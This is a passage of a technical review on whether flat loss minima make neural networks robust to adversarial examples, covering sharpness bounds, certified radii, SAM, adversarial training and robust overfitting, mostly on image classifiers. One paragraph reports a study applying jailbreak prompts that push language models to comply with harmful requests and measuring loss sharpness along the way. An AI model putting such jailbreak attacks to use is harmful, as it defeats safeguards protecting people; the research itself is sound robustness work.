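The derivation starts with the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights of class j, which is (ŷⱼ − yⱼ)φ(x), where yⱼ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Differentiating again removes yⱼ, because the label does not depend on the weights. The second derivatives for class j's weights add up to ŷⱼ(1 − ŷⱼ)‖φ(x)‖², and summing over the classes gives the trace.

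The middle factor measures the network's uncertainty. It is close to zero when the network gives nearly all the probability to one class. With two classes, it peaks at 0.5 when both are equally likely. κ doesn't depend on the correct label, so it is as small when the network is confidently wrong as when it is confidently right.

Measuring curvature only in the last layer misses less than one might expect. A ReLU unit is piecewise linear, so it adds no curvature except at the kink. The curvature comes from the softmax and the loss, and passes back through the earlier layers by matrix multiplication. If it vanishes at the output, it also vanishes for the weights within each earlier layer. Walter and colleagues point out that this reasoning fails for transformers, because attention layers can add their own curvature.

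κ doesn't depend only on the function that the network computes. Rescaling the last layer against all the features together leaves it unchanged, but a footnote in Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *The Uncanny Valley*, an earlier paper by the same group, concedes that rescaling individual units can change it. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found another gap. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class raises all the scores by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same, but ‖w‖² changes and κ changes with it. One standard convention sets the weights of a reference class to zero. Compared with weights centred on zero, it doubles κ on average. In five CIFAR-10 networks that Opazo trained normally, the excess over the centred value was at most about 12% and shrank during training, so this distorts ordinary comparisons only slightly.

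### From relative sharpness to a certified radius

Walter and colleagues use κ to bound how much an attacker can raise the loss. Their argument has four steps:

1. A change to the image of length at most ε moves the features by at most Cε, where C is the Lipschitz constant of φ.
2. If the feature vector has length at least r, the new features equal φ(x) + ΔAφ(x), where A is a rotation or reflection and Δ is at most Cε/r.
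3. The last layer is linear, so this has the same effect as keeping φ(x) and changing the weights from w to w + ΔwA.
4. A Taylor expansion of the loss around w gives a slope term, a curvature term of at most ½Δ²κ, and a remainder that depends on third derivatives.

At a minimum the slope term should vanish. With k classes and m features, the published bound for every change δ of length at most ε is then

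L(x + δ) − L(x) ≤ C²ε²κ/(2r²) + C⁶ε³km/(24r³).

It assumes a cross-entropy loss, images rescaled to a length of at most 1, a feature extractor with Lipschitz constant C, feature vectors no shorter than r, and weights at a minimum of the loss.

To turn the bound into a certified radius, choose the largest acceptable rise in loss, τ, and find the largest ε for which the right-hand side stays below it. Lower sharpness gives a larger radius, but only up to a point. When κ reaches zero, the cubic term remains and the radius levels off at

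(r/C²) · (24τ/(km))^(1/3).

Even a perfectly flat loss would therefore guarantee stability only within a finite distance of the input, and that distance is short if the feature extractor amplifies small changes. For ten classes, 512 features and a tolerance of ln 10 (about 2.3), the limit is 0.22r/C². Walter and colleagues do not present the bound as a practical guarantee, and they expect C to be large in realistic networks.

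### Errors in the certificate

The published bound is incorrect as it stands. Training finds a minimum of the average loss, where the slopes with respect to the weights cancel across images, but the slope for an individual image need not be zero. Opazo gives a counterexample with three training examples that all have x = 1. Two belong to class 1 and one to class 0, so the best classifier gives class 1 a probability of 2/3. At that point, the slopes for the two class-1 examples cancel the slope for the class-0 example. Lowering x to 0.99 raises the loss on a class-1 example by 0.00232, but the published bound on this rise is 0.000011, less than one two-hundredth of the actual rise.

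The bound fails even when the network is more confident. For a correctly classified image, the slope and the curvature both shrink roughly in proportion to the probability of error, so the slope still dominates for small enough changes. Opazo measured this on five CIFAR-10 ResNets, with 2,048 test images each, by moving the features in the direction that raises the loss fastest. When the move was 0.1% of the length of the feature vector, the slope term, which the bound omits, was typically 10.6 times the curvature term. For moves of up to 0.3%, the actual rise in loss exceeded the curvature term in every case.

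The cubic term also needs a correction, because it leaves out the size of the weights. Suppose the two features are the inputs themselves, x = (0.9, 0.01), and the classes have weights (0, 2000) and (0, −2000). The correct class leads by 40, so κ is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ and the slope is negligible. Under the published bound, a change of length 0.02 can raise the loss by less than 0.000002. But changing the second input from 0.01 to −0.01, which is a change of that length, reverses the lead and raises the loss to 40. The corrected term would grow with the cube of ‖w‖, so the limiting radius would shrink as the weights grew.

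Opazo gives a bound that keeps the slope and needs neither a minimum nor a cubic term. For any change d to the features,

L(φ + d) − L(φ) ≤ ‖d‖ · ‖g‖ + D²‖d‖²/8,

where g is now the gradient of the loss with respect to the features and D is the greatest distance between the weight vectors of two classes. For a tolerance τ, the certified radius in feature space is

2τ/(‖g‖ + √(‖g‖² + D²τ/2)).

Dividing this radius by C gives a radius for the image. The bound is tight for very small changes, at about 1.04 times the actual rise in loss for moves of 0.001%, but for moves of 1% it is typically 38 times too high. It includes the slope of the loss and the distance between the class weights, but no term that measures how flat the loss is.

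### Making a network flatter without changing its predictions

Suppose a network chooses between two classes, and the correct class scores higher by a margin of 5. Doubling the last layer's weights and any biases doubles every score on every input, so the network's predictions stay the same. In the table, we assume that the two classes' weight vectors were one unit apart before the doubling.

| | Original network | Last layer doubled |
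|---|---|---|
| Margin | 5 | 10 |
| Probability of the correct class | 99.33% | 99.995% |
| Σŷ(1 − ŷ) | 0.0133 | 0.000091 |
| ‖w‖², relative to the original | 1 | 4 |
| κ, relative to the original | 1 | 0.027 |
| Distance from the features to the decision boundary | 5 | 5 |
| Opazo's certified radius in feature space | 2.3 | 1.2 |

*Opazo's radius uses the largest tolerance that still guarantees a correct answer.*

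The uncertainty factor falls 146-fold and ‖w‖² rises fourfold, so relative sharpness falls about 37-fold. Every adversarial example that fools the original network still fools the new one, and a perfect attack would give the same robust accuracy for both. The boundary has not moved, but Opazo's certificate, though still valid, halves because its curvature term allows for the larger weights.

Rescaling between layers shows that a sharp minimum need not be fragile, and doubling the last layer shows that a flat one need not be robust. Ma and Ying's squared-error result doesn't contradict this, because under squared error, doubling the output would make the network miss its targets and raise the loss. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows, so each doubling lowers the loss on a correctly classified image.

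Other measures of curvature fail in the same way. Scaling up the last layer increases its weights only linearly, while the curvature at a correctly classified image falls exponentially with the margin. The curvature multiplied by any fixed power of the weights' size therefore still approaches zero. For images close to the boundary, relative sharpness can rise at first. At a margin of 1, doubling the last layer multiplies it by 2.1, and it falls only with further scaling.

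### Stable basins with abrupt edges

Walter and colleagues used this scaling to vary flatness without retraining, whereas sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) would have changed the features as well as the last layer. They trained a ResNet-18 normally on CIFAR-10 and multiplied its last-layer weights by factors s from 0.25 to 50. They then followed an ℓ2 PGD attack with 25 steps of 0.001, for a total radius of 0.025, a twentieth of the standard. At this radius, the original network still classified 90.33% of the test images correctly.

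As the bound predicts, the loss rose less along these paths when the last layer was larger. At s = 0.5 it rose steadily from the first step, while at s = 50 it stayed almost constant for much of the path and then rose sharply. Walter and colleagues call the level stretch a basin and its edge the take-off point. The width of the basin varied from image to image.

The shape follows from the two-class loss formula, ln(1 + e^(−s × margin)). The rows below show successive stages of an attack that pushes an image across the boundary.

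| Margin in the original network | Loss, s = 1 | Loss, s = 2 | Loss, s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.000045 | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.000045 |
| 0 (decision boundary) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 2.13 | 10.0 |

Scaling flattens the loss on the correct side of the boundary and steepens it on the wrong side, but it doesn't move the boundary, so the basin can extend only that far. A sudden rise in a plotted loss curve doesn't always mean that the image has crossed the boundary. Each curve shows the loss as a share of its highest value on the path, so a loss that grows from 10⁻⁶⁰ to a peak of 10⁻⁵⁰ also looks like an abrupt jump.

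Within the unscaled network, images with lower relative sharpness tended to have wider basins, though the correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100. The boundary tends to be further from images on which the network is more confident. This pattern doesn't carry over to comparisons between networks. Walter and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-18 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and found basins about 20 times as wide as the ordinary network's, yet the trace of its Hessian was 1.0, compared with 0.6. The robust network was slightly sharper because it was less confident.

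### Flatness that hides adversarial examples

A ten-step PGD attack with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, computed separately for each scaled network, reduced accuracy to 0% at s = 1 but left it at the clean accuracy of 93% at s = 100. Relative sharpness fell as apparent robustness rose, so a plot of one against the other would seem to confirm that flatness makes networks robust.

The adversarial examples computed at s = 1 still fooled the scaled networks every time, so the fresh attack failed because of a weakness in the attack rather than greater robustness in the networks. Walter and colleagues describe the result as gradient masking, which had also made defensive distillation look more robust than it was.

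The size of the gradient explains the attack's failure better than their claim that a gradient-based attack needs curvature to succeed. That claim cannot be right in general, because FGSM succeeds against a linear classifier, whose score has no curvature. At s = 100, a margin of 5 becomes 500, and the computed gradient rounds to zero, as it did for the linear classifier with enlarged weights. Dividing the scores by 100 before computing the loss would restore the original attack.

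### A ridge and a flat valley

During a successful attack, the loss surface around the image first becomes sharper and then flatter. Walter and colleagues described this pattern in 2024 and later measured it again on the ordinary ResNet-18, using ten PGD steps of 2/255 and a radius of 8/255. Relative sharpness peaked after the first few steps and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept rising to around 40, which means that the network gave the correct class a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Walter and colleagues call the flat region an uncanny valley because it looks as safe as the region around a correctly classified image.

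The formula for κ explains both the ridge and the valley. With two classes and a fixed feature length, κ is nearly 38 times as high at the boundary as at a margin of 5, and it has the same value at margins of 5 and −5. An attack that moves an image across the boundary must therefore cross the ridge, and κ falls again as the network becomes confident in the wrong answer.

"Flat" here means only that the loss has little curvature. Walter and colleagues write that the gradients nearly vanish in the valley, but their own formula contradicts this for cross-entropy. The gradient for the weights of class j is (ŷⱼ − yⱼ)φ(x), and at a confident mistake ŷⱼ − yⱼ is close to −1 for the correct class and 1 for the predicted one. The loss there is more like a steep, even slope than a valley floor. PGD stops raising the loss because the attack has reached the edge of the permitted radius.

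Walter and colleagues found the same pattern in ResNet-18, WideResNet-28-4, DenseNet-121 and VGG-11 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the clean images already lay in fairly sharp regions, but the attacks still ended in flat ones. A single step, equivalent to FGSM, often stopped on the ridge. In the later paper, estimated sharpness also rose and fell in four earlier layers of the WideResNet, which supports the decision to measure only the last layer.

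Adversarial training moved the valley further from the image. Networks were trained at radii from 1/255 to 8/255 and attacked with 20 PGD steps at 12/255. Sharpness peaked later in networks trained at larger radii, and in those trained above 5/255 the attack never left sharp regions. An attack of 50 steps at 24/255 reached flat regions in these networks too. The most robust networks were therefore sharper than the others over much of the attack path.

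The evidence from language models is weaker. The 2024 study tested three models with attack prompts designed to make them comply with harmful requests. For Vicuna, the loss surface became sharper and then gradually flatter. The effect was smaller for Guanaco, and Llama 2 stayed in comparatively sharp regions on average. Some individual attacks on every model still showed the full pattern of sharpening and then flattening.

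Since strong adversarial examples lie in unusually flat places, sharpness might help detect them. In a preliminary test on the WideResNet, a single sharpness threshold separated clean images from adversarial ones with 92% accuracy. An attacker who knew the threshold could aim for an ordinary level of sharpness instead of the lowest, because the surface passes through the same levels on both sides of the ridge. The researchers did not test this adaptive attack.

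### What "local but not global" means

Walter and colleagues conclude that flatness implies local but not global robustness. When the loss at an image is flat around the weights, it also rises slowly around the image, as long as the change to the image is small enough. That limit depends on how strongly the feature extractor amplifies the change and how close the features lie to the decision boundary, and flatness does not determine it. An ordinary ResNet-18 kept 90.33% accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.025 but none at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, which permits changes up to 70 times as long.

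Global robustness would require correct answers throughout the standard radius. The researchers argue that the loss would then have to curve sharply away from the data, which fits the sharper surroundings they found in adversarially trained networks. Flatness at the image cannot ensure global robustness, because it describes only the nearby loss, and the network can still make a confident mistake a little further away.

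Yoo and Yoon (2026) take a more favourable view of flatness in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*. They study data augmentation, which trains a network on altered images that keep their original labels, and use flat minima to derive a condition under which it protects against many kinds of shift in the data. The condition correlated strongly with robustness in practice, and their tests on CIFAR and ImageNet included both adversarial attacks and common corruptions such as noise and blur. The scaling example does not rule out this correlation, because scaling changes only a network's confidence, while augmentation changes the features it learns. Flatness may therefore accompany robustness under augmentation but not under scaling.

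A more informative measure would exclude confidence. In feature space, the distance to the boundary with another class is the margin between the two scores divided by the distance between the two classes' weight vectors. Doubling the last layer doubles both the margin and the distance between the weight vectors, so the distance to the boundary stays at 5. Dividing the smallest distance to any boundary by C gives a radius within which no change to the image can alter the prediction. Computing C exactly is NP-hard, but the formula still shows that a change of weights can enlarge this radius only by moving the features further from the boundary or making them respond less to small changes in the image.

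## Does training for flat minima on ordinary images make a network robust?

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) trains on unmodified images and seeks weights around which the loss on those images stays low. It makes image classifiers more robust to very small perturbations and usually more accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the robustness gain disappears by a radius of 5/255. Even at smaller radii, mild adversarial training makes a network far more robust than SAM does and lowers clean accuracy only slightly.

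### One step of SAM

Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced the method in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020). They wanted better accuracy on new data, not resistance to attacks. One training step runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and compute the gradient g of their average loss with respect to the weights w.
2. Climb the loss by moving a fixed distance ρ in the direction of g, to w + ρg/‖g‖.
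3. Compute the gradient again at this higher point, using the same images.
4. Return to w and take an ordinary downhill step there with the gradient from step 3.

SAM computes two gradients per step instead of one, so training takes about twice as much computation.

Suppose a network has two weights and the loss is ½(100w₁² + w₂²), which curves 100 times as strongly along w₁ as along w₂. At w = (0.1, 1), the gradient is (10, 1). With ρ = 0.1, SAM's uphill step ends at about (0.2, 1.01), where the gradient is (19.95, 1.01). SAM therefore moves almost twice as far as ordinary training along w₁ and about the same distance along w₂. On a surface with many minima, these longer steps can carry the weights out of a narrow valley.

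Several variants of SAM change the climb. ASAM adapts it to the scale of the weights, so rescaling one layer against the next makes no difference. ESAM saves computation by using only part of the data for some calculations. *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that SAM mostly penalises the size of the gradient g, because a climb of length ρ raises the loss by about ρ‖g‖, and that curvature matters only late in training, when the gradient is small. The paper's variant, LE-SAM, fixes the approximate rise in loss instead of the distance, so it climbs further where the gradient is small. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, LE-SAM reached a flatter minimum than SAM and a clean accuracy of 81.5%, compared with 80.2% for SAM and 78.3% for ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

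### Perturbing the weights instead of the images

SAM and adversarial training both minimise a worst-case loss:

SAM: minimise over w the maximum over ‖u‖₂ ≤ ρ of [ the average of L(x, y; w + u) ].

Adversarial training: minimise over w the average of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; w) ].

In *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) compare the two methods. Changing a layer's input can have the same effect as changing its weights, so they expect a network trained to withstand one kind of change to withstand the other better too.

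However, SAM usually looks for the one weight change that most raises the average loss over a batch, whereas adversarial training looks for the worst change to each image separately and then averages the losses. *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (2024) describes 1-SAM, a version that computes a separate weight change for each example. 1-SAM improves clean accuracy the most, while a single shared change brings no improvement over SGD unless the batches are small. Even 1-SAM only limits the length of the weight change, without checking whether an attacker could produce the same effect by altering the image.

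### A model with one robust feature

Zhang and colleagues support their argument with a small model in which they can calculate the best weights:

- The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
- One robust feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. A small perturbation cannot reverse its sign.
- There are n non-robust features, x₂ to xₙ₊₁. Each follows a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. A perturbation of size η is enough to cancel the information in such a feature.

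The classifier predicts the sign of w₁x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ₊₁. The non-robust features x₂, …, xₙ₊₁ are interchangeable, so they all get the same weight, which we can set to 1 because only its ratio to w₁ affects the prediction. A larger w₁ means the classifier relies more on the robust feature x₁.

The best classifier adds up the evidence for y = +1 from each feature. On a logarithmic scale, this evidence is x₁ · ln(p/(1 − p)) for the robust feature and 2ηxᵢ for each non-robust one. Dividing by 2η gives the weight that ordinary training should find:

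w₁ = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2η).

The attack moves each non-robust feature by ε towards the wrong class, which reduces its mean from η to η − ε. Replacing η with η − ε in the formula multiplies w₁ by η/(η − ε). In this model the attacker cannot change x₁, although in a linear classifier a small change to x₁ would also lower the score a little.

SAM uses unaltered data and chooses the w₁ that gives the best accuracy after the most damaging change to w₁ of up to ρ. Accuracy falls slightly faster when w₁ is too small than when it is too large, so the safest value lies just above the ordinary optimum. Zhang and colleagues calculate that SAM multiplies w₁ by about 1 + 2ρ²/3 when ρ is small.

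For p = 0.95, η = 0.1 and n = 100, the formulas give the following results.

| Training | Factor on w₁ | w₁ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 14.7 | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.05 | 1.0017 | 14.7 | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.05 | 2 | 29.4 | 95.1% | 95.0% |

Zhang and colleagues write both radii as ε, but the one in adversarial training limits changes to the input, while the one in SAM limits changes to the weights. A change of 0.05 is half the mean of a non-robust feature but only about 0.3% of w₁, so it is a much weaker perturbation for SAM. According to the formula, SAM would need a ρ of about 1.2 to match the factor of 2, but the approximation no longer holds for a value that large.

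The published factor is also too high. The proof omits a multiplier of 1/(2n) from an exponent, and correcting this gives a factor of about 1 + ρ²/(3n), or 1.000008 in this example. SAM still shifts w₁ in the right direction, but by a negligible amount. The theorem also assumes that SAM perturbs only w₁, whereas real SAM perturbs all the weights. The model therefore gives little reason to expect the sizeable gains that Zhang and colleagues measured in real networks.

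### Results at a small radius

Most of the experiments used a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, trained for 100 passes through the data. The main test was AutoAttack at an ℓ2 radius of 32/255 (about 0.125), a quarter of the standard radius. A change of this size, spread evenly over a CIFAR image, moves each colour value by only about 0.6 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Training on CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 32/255 |
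|---|---|---|
| Adam | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| SGD | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.5 | 77.8% | 30.1% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 16/255 | 74.3% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 128/255 | 64.2% | 57.5% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 72.1% | 58.6% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 58.3% | 52.4% |

On CIFAR-10, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) with ρ = 0.4 raised robust accuracy from 31.7% with SGD to 51.8%, and left clean accuracy almost unchanged (94.7%, compared with 94.5% for SGD). Adversarial training at an ℓ2 radius of 128/255 reached a higher robust accuracy, 84.8%, but a lower clean accuracy, 89.2%.

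For SAM at ρ = 0.3 on CIFAR-10, one of the paper's tables gives 47.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and another gives 57.8%. The lower figure is probably right, because the same network's accuracy was only 53.5% under ten-step PGD at the same radius, and AutoAttack should be at least as strong.

On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 2.5% with SGD to 10.3% with SAM. Adversarial training reached 32.8%, but clean accuracy fell from 57.4% to 41.6%. SAM's gains on CIFAR-10 also depended on the architecture. It added 11.9 points for the PreActResNet-18 in one comparison, but only 2.4 for a WideResNet and 2.9 for DeiT, a vision transformer.

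Gradient masking does not seem to explain the improvement. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack lowered the SGD network's accuracy 9.8 points further than ten-step PGD did. For SAM with ρ = 0.4, the difference was 6.8 points. If gradient masking were causing PGD to miss adversarial examples for the SAM network, the difference should have been larger for SAM than for SGD.

The SAM variants do not show a simple relation between flatness and robustness. At ρ = 0.5, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 58.4% for SAM, 53.6% for ESAM and 44.2% for ASAM, though the same ρ allows different weight changes in ASAM. Wang and colleagues found that LE-SAM reached flatter minima than SAM and made a small further gain in robustness. Under PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, accuracy rose from 55.5% with SAM to 57.9% with LE-SAM on CIFAR-10, and from 27.5% to 29.9% on CIFAR-100.

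Zhang and colleagues also tested DistilBERT, a small language model, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. SAM cut the success rate of two attacks that altered words in the reviews, from 22.7% to 17.1% for one and from 84.1% to 74.5% for the other, while clean accuracy rose from 84.4% to 84.6%. Adding adversarial examples from one attack to the training data worked slightly better than SAM against that attack but worse against the other, and SAM had the advantage of not requiring the attack to be known in advance.

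### The choice of baseline

Zhang and colleagues open their paper by comparing the robust accuracy of networks trained on CIFAR-100 with SAM (25.4%) and with Adam (3.4%), a popular optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. SAM's robust accuracy is more than seven times Adam's, but only 2.2 times that of SGD. The paper's full tables include both baselines.

Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, found the same gap between optimisers on seven datasets. Networks trained with SGD had about the same clean accuracy as those trained with Adam or the similar RMSProp, but were much more robust to random noise and adversarial attacks.

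Their explanation is that images contain patterns at some spatial frequencies that hardly affect accuracy on ordinary images, so training leaves the network's response to them largely unconstrained. SGD moves a weight in proportion to its gradient, so a weight with a tiny gradient hardly changes, but Adam enlarges the steps for such weights. In a simplified linear model, this led to larger weights and less robustness. Deep networks trained with Adam or RMSProp also tended to have larger Lipschitz constants than those trained with SGD.

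Switching from Adam to SGD, which does not explicitly search for flat minima, raises robust accuracy by 8 points on CIFAR-100 and 18 on CIFAR-10. SAM with ρ = 0.4 adds another 14 points on CIFAR-100 and 20 on CIFAR-10.

### Larger perturbations

The gains shrink quickly as the radius grows. Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023) also tested an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-100 in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*. Under ten-step PGD, networks trained with SAM at ρ = 0.4 had 6.5% accuracy, compared with 1.7% for ordinary training and 46.6% for adversarial training at 1/255.

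Crawford and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 at radii up to the standard 8/255. Their attack ran for 100 steps and pushed each image towards a chosen wrong class. Causing a specific error is harder than causing an arbitrary one, so the accuracies at 1/255 are higher than in the other two studies.

| ℓ∞ radius | SGD | SAM, ρ = 0.3 | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 79.1% | – |
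| 3/255 | 3.7% | 7.5% | 83.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 78.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 61.6% |

*Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a targeted PGD attack.*

The pattern fits their finding that SAM mainly removes blind spots specific to one network, which matter most at small radii. When they plotted the loss around attacked images, the blind spots lay in narrow pits, while the loss around examples that used features of the data was about as smooth as it was around ordinary images.

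Zhang and colleagues instead attribute SAM's gains to more robust features. Crawford and colleagues' measurements contradict this on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. On SVHN, the perturbation needed to alter the features averaged 0.021 in ℓ∞ with ordinary training, 0.019 with SAM and 0.045 with adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues' model cannot settle the question because it contains only features of the data and no blind spots.

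### SAM as a substitute for adversarial training

Zhang and colleagues suggest using SAM instead of adversarial training when clean accuracy matters more than robustness. Their main comparison is biased towards SAM because the adversarially trained networks were trained at much larger radii than the one tested, so they lose clean accuracy to gain protection that the test does not measure. On CIFAR-100, adversarial training at an ℓ∞ radius of only 1/255 gives 72.1% clean accuracy, compared with 58.3% at a larger radius. It also gives higher robust accuracy in the test.

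On CIFAR-10, mild adversarial training costs almost no clean accuracy, as Wei and colleagues' own results show.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ 1/255 | ℓ∞ 2/255 | ℓ2 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 94.6% | 39.6% | 8.9% | 51.7% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 56.1% | 15.6% | 64.4% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 16/255 | 94.5% | 82.2% | 61.7% | 84.5% |

*The last three columns give accuracy under ten-step PGD.*

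The choice is less clear on CIFAR-100. Compared with SAM at ρ = 0.4, adversarial training at an ℓ2 radius of 16/255 lowers clean accuracy by 4.4 points and raises robust accuracy by 32.5 points. Someone who cannot accept any loss of clean accuracy would still choose SAM. On Tiny ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues tried adversarial training only at the larger radii, so the 16-point loss there is weak evidence about milder versions.

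They also report that SAM does better than adversarial training on images with common corruptions such as fog, blur and noise. This evidence is doubtful because the scores are so uniformly low that they suggest a fault in the test. One adversarially trained network classified 84.5% of clean images correctly but only 12% to 18% under each of nine corruptions, including a change of brightness, where guessing would give 10%. Even if the scores are correct, they do not show that SAM does better than ordinary training, since SAM with ρ = 0.3 averaged 32.6% and SGD averaged 34.9%.

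SAM's clearest advantage over adversarial training is that it needs less compute. It adds one gradient computation to each training step, while ten-step PGD adds ten. Adversarial training with a one-step attack would need about as much compute as SAM, but neither paper compares the robustness of the two. One-step training failed at a radius of 8/255 in Mądry and colleagues' experiments, though it might do better at the much smaller radii where SAM helps.

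## Does flatness help when the network is already trained on adversarial examples?

Training for a flat adversarial loss usually raises robust accuracy by a few points. Most of this gain comes from limiting robust overfitting, in which an adversarially trained network becomes more robust on its training images but less robust on new ones. Stopping training early gives much of the same benefit.

### Robust overfitting

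Ordinary training can usually continue until the network fits every training image without harming its accuracy on new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that continuing adversarial training can reduce robust accuracy on new images. They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and tested the network with ten-step PGD throughout training. Robust accuracy on the test images peaked at 56.8%, soon after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. After that, the adversarial loss kept falling on the training images but rose on the test images. By the end of training, robust accuracy had fallen to 48.6%.

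| Dataset and radius | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The best figures are slightly too high, because the researchers used the test images to find the best moment.

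Larger networks and smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent the decline. Penalties on large weights and common data augmentation methods did no better than early stopping, which keeps the weights from the point in training when robust accuracy on held-out images was highest. TRADES also overfits, and in a repeat of its CIFAR-10 experiment, robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 56.8%, about the same as the 56.6% published for TRADES under a similar attack. Differences in when training stopped may therefore explain much of TRADES's nine-point lead over Mądry and colleagues' network on RobustBench.

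More data also reduces the problem. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), a network trained without synthetic images performed best before the 90th of 400 passes through the data, while one trained with 20 million synthetic images performed best at the end of training.

The loss on test images worsens even more than accuracy does. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without early stopping. According to their supplementary material, its adversarial loss ended at 0.19 on training images and 3.91 on test images. Giving all ten classes equal probability would produce a loss of only 2.3. The network's test loss was higher because it was confident in its mistakes.

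### Adversarial weight perturbation

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) tries to limit robust overfitting by flattening the adversarial loss. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) introduced it with this objective:

minimise over w the maximum over u of [ the average of ( the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; w + u) ) ].

Each image has its own perturbation δ, but all the images in a batch share the weight change u. In each layer l, the change can be at most a fraction γ of the size of the weights, so ‖uₗ‖ ≤ γ‖wₗ‖. One training step runs as follows:

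1. Attack each image in the batch with ten-step PGD, using the current weights.
2. Hold the altered images fixed and compute how their average loss changes with each weight.
3. Move each layer's weights uphill by γ times the layer's size.
4. Compute the gradient again at this higher point, return to the original weights and take an ordinary downhill step with the new gradient.

AWP therefore takes the same kind of ascent step on the weights as SAM, but uses the adversarial loss. This adds only about 8% to the computation needed for adversarial training, which already computes about eleven gradients per step.

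With a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, AWP raised the best robust accuracy during training from 52.8% to 55.4% under 20-step PGD, and robust accuracy at the end of training from 44.4% to 54.7%. The gain is larger at the end because AWP reduces overfitting, but AWP still adds 2.6 points when early stopping is used.

The gains also held under AutoAttack. The following results are for WideResNets on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, with early stopping and γ = 0.005.

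| Training method | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy with AWP | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 86.07% | 85.57% | 52.60% | 54.04% |
| TRADES | 84.65% | 85.36% | 53.08% | 56.17% |
| Adversarial training after pre-training on other images | 87.89% | 88.33% | 54.92% | 57.39% |
| Adversarial training with unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 88.25% | 59.53% | 60.05% |

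AWP added only half a point when the network also trained on unlabelled photographs. One likely reason is that the extra data had already reduced overfitting.

Raising γ to 0.02 flattened the adversarial loss further but lowered robust accuracy on both training and test images. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* concludes that flatness narrows the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images, which helps only if the network is robust enough on its training images.

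### Measuring the flatness of the adversarial loss

Measuring this flatness requires changing the weights and recomputing the adversarial loss. Two earlier studies computed adversarial examples once, on the original network, and reused them after each weight change. Neither study found the expected link between flatness and robustness.

This shortcut fails because changing the weights can make the old adversarial examples harmless without making the network less vulnerable to a new attack, as happened when half the linear classifier's weights changed sign. The adversarial loss at each point in weight space depends on the worst perturbations for those weights, so the attack has to run again there.

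Stutz and colleagues recompute the attack in both of their measures. The average-case measure is

the average over u of [ the maximum over δ of L(x + δ, y; w + u) ] − the maximum over δ of L(x + δ, y; w),

where u is a random change to the weights. The worst-case measure replaces the average over u with a maximum, and PGD searches for u and the image perturbations together. Both measures give the rise in adversarial loss, so a lower value means a flatter surface.

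The limit on the weight change u is again a fraction of each layer's size. The fraction is 0.5 for random changes. Worst-case changes do far more damage, so the researchers used much smaller fractions for them, such as 0.003. If one layer's weights grow tenfold and the next layer's shrink tenfold, the permitted changes scale with them, so this rescaling doesn't affect either measure.

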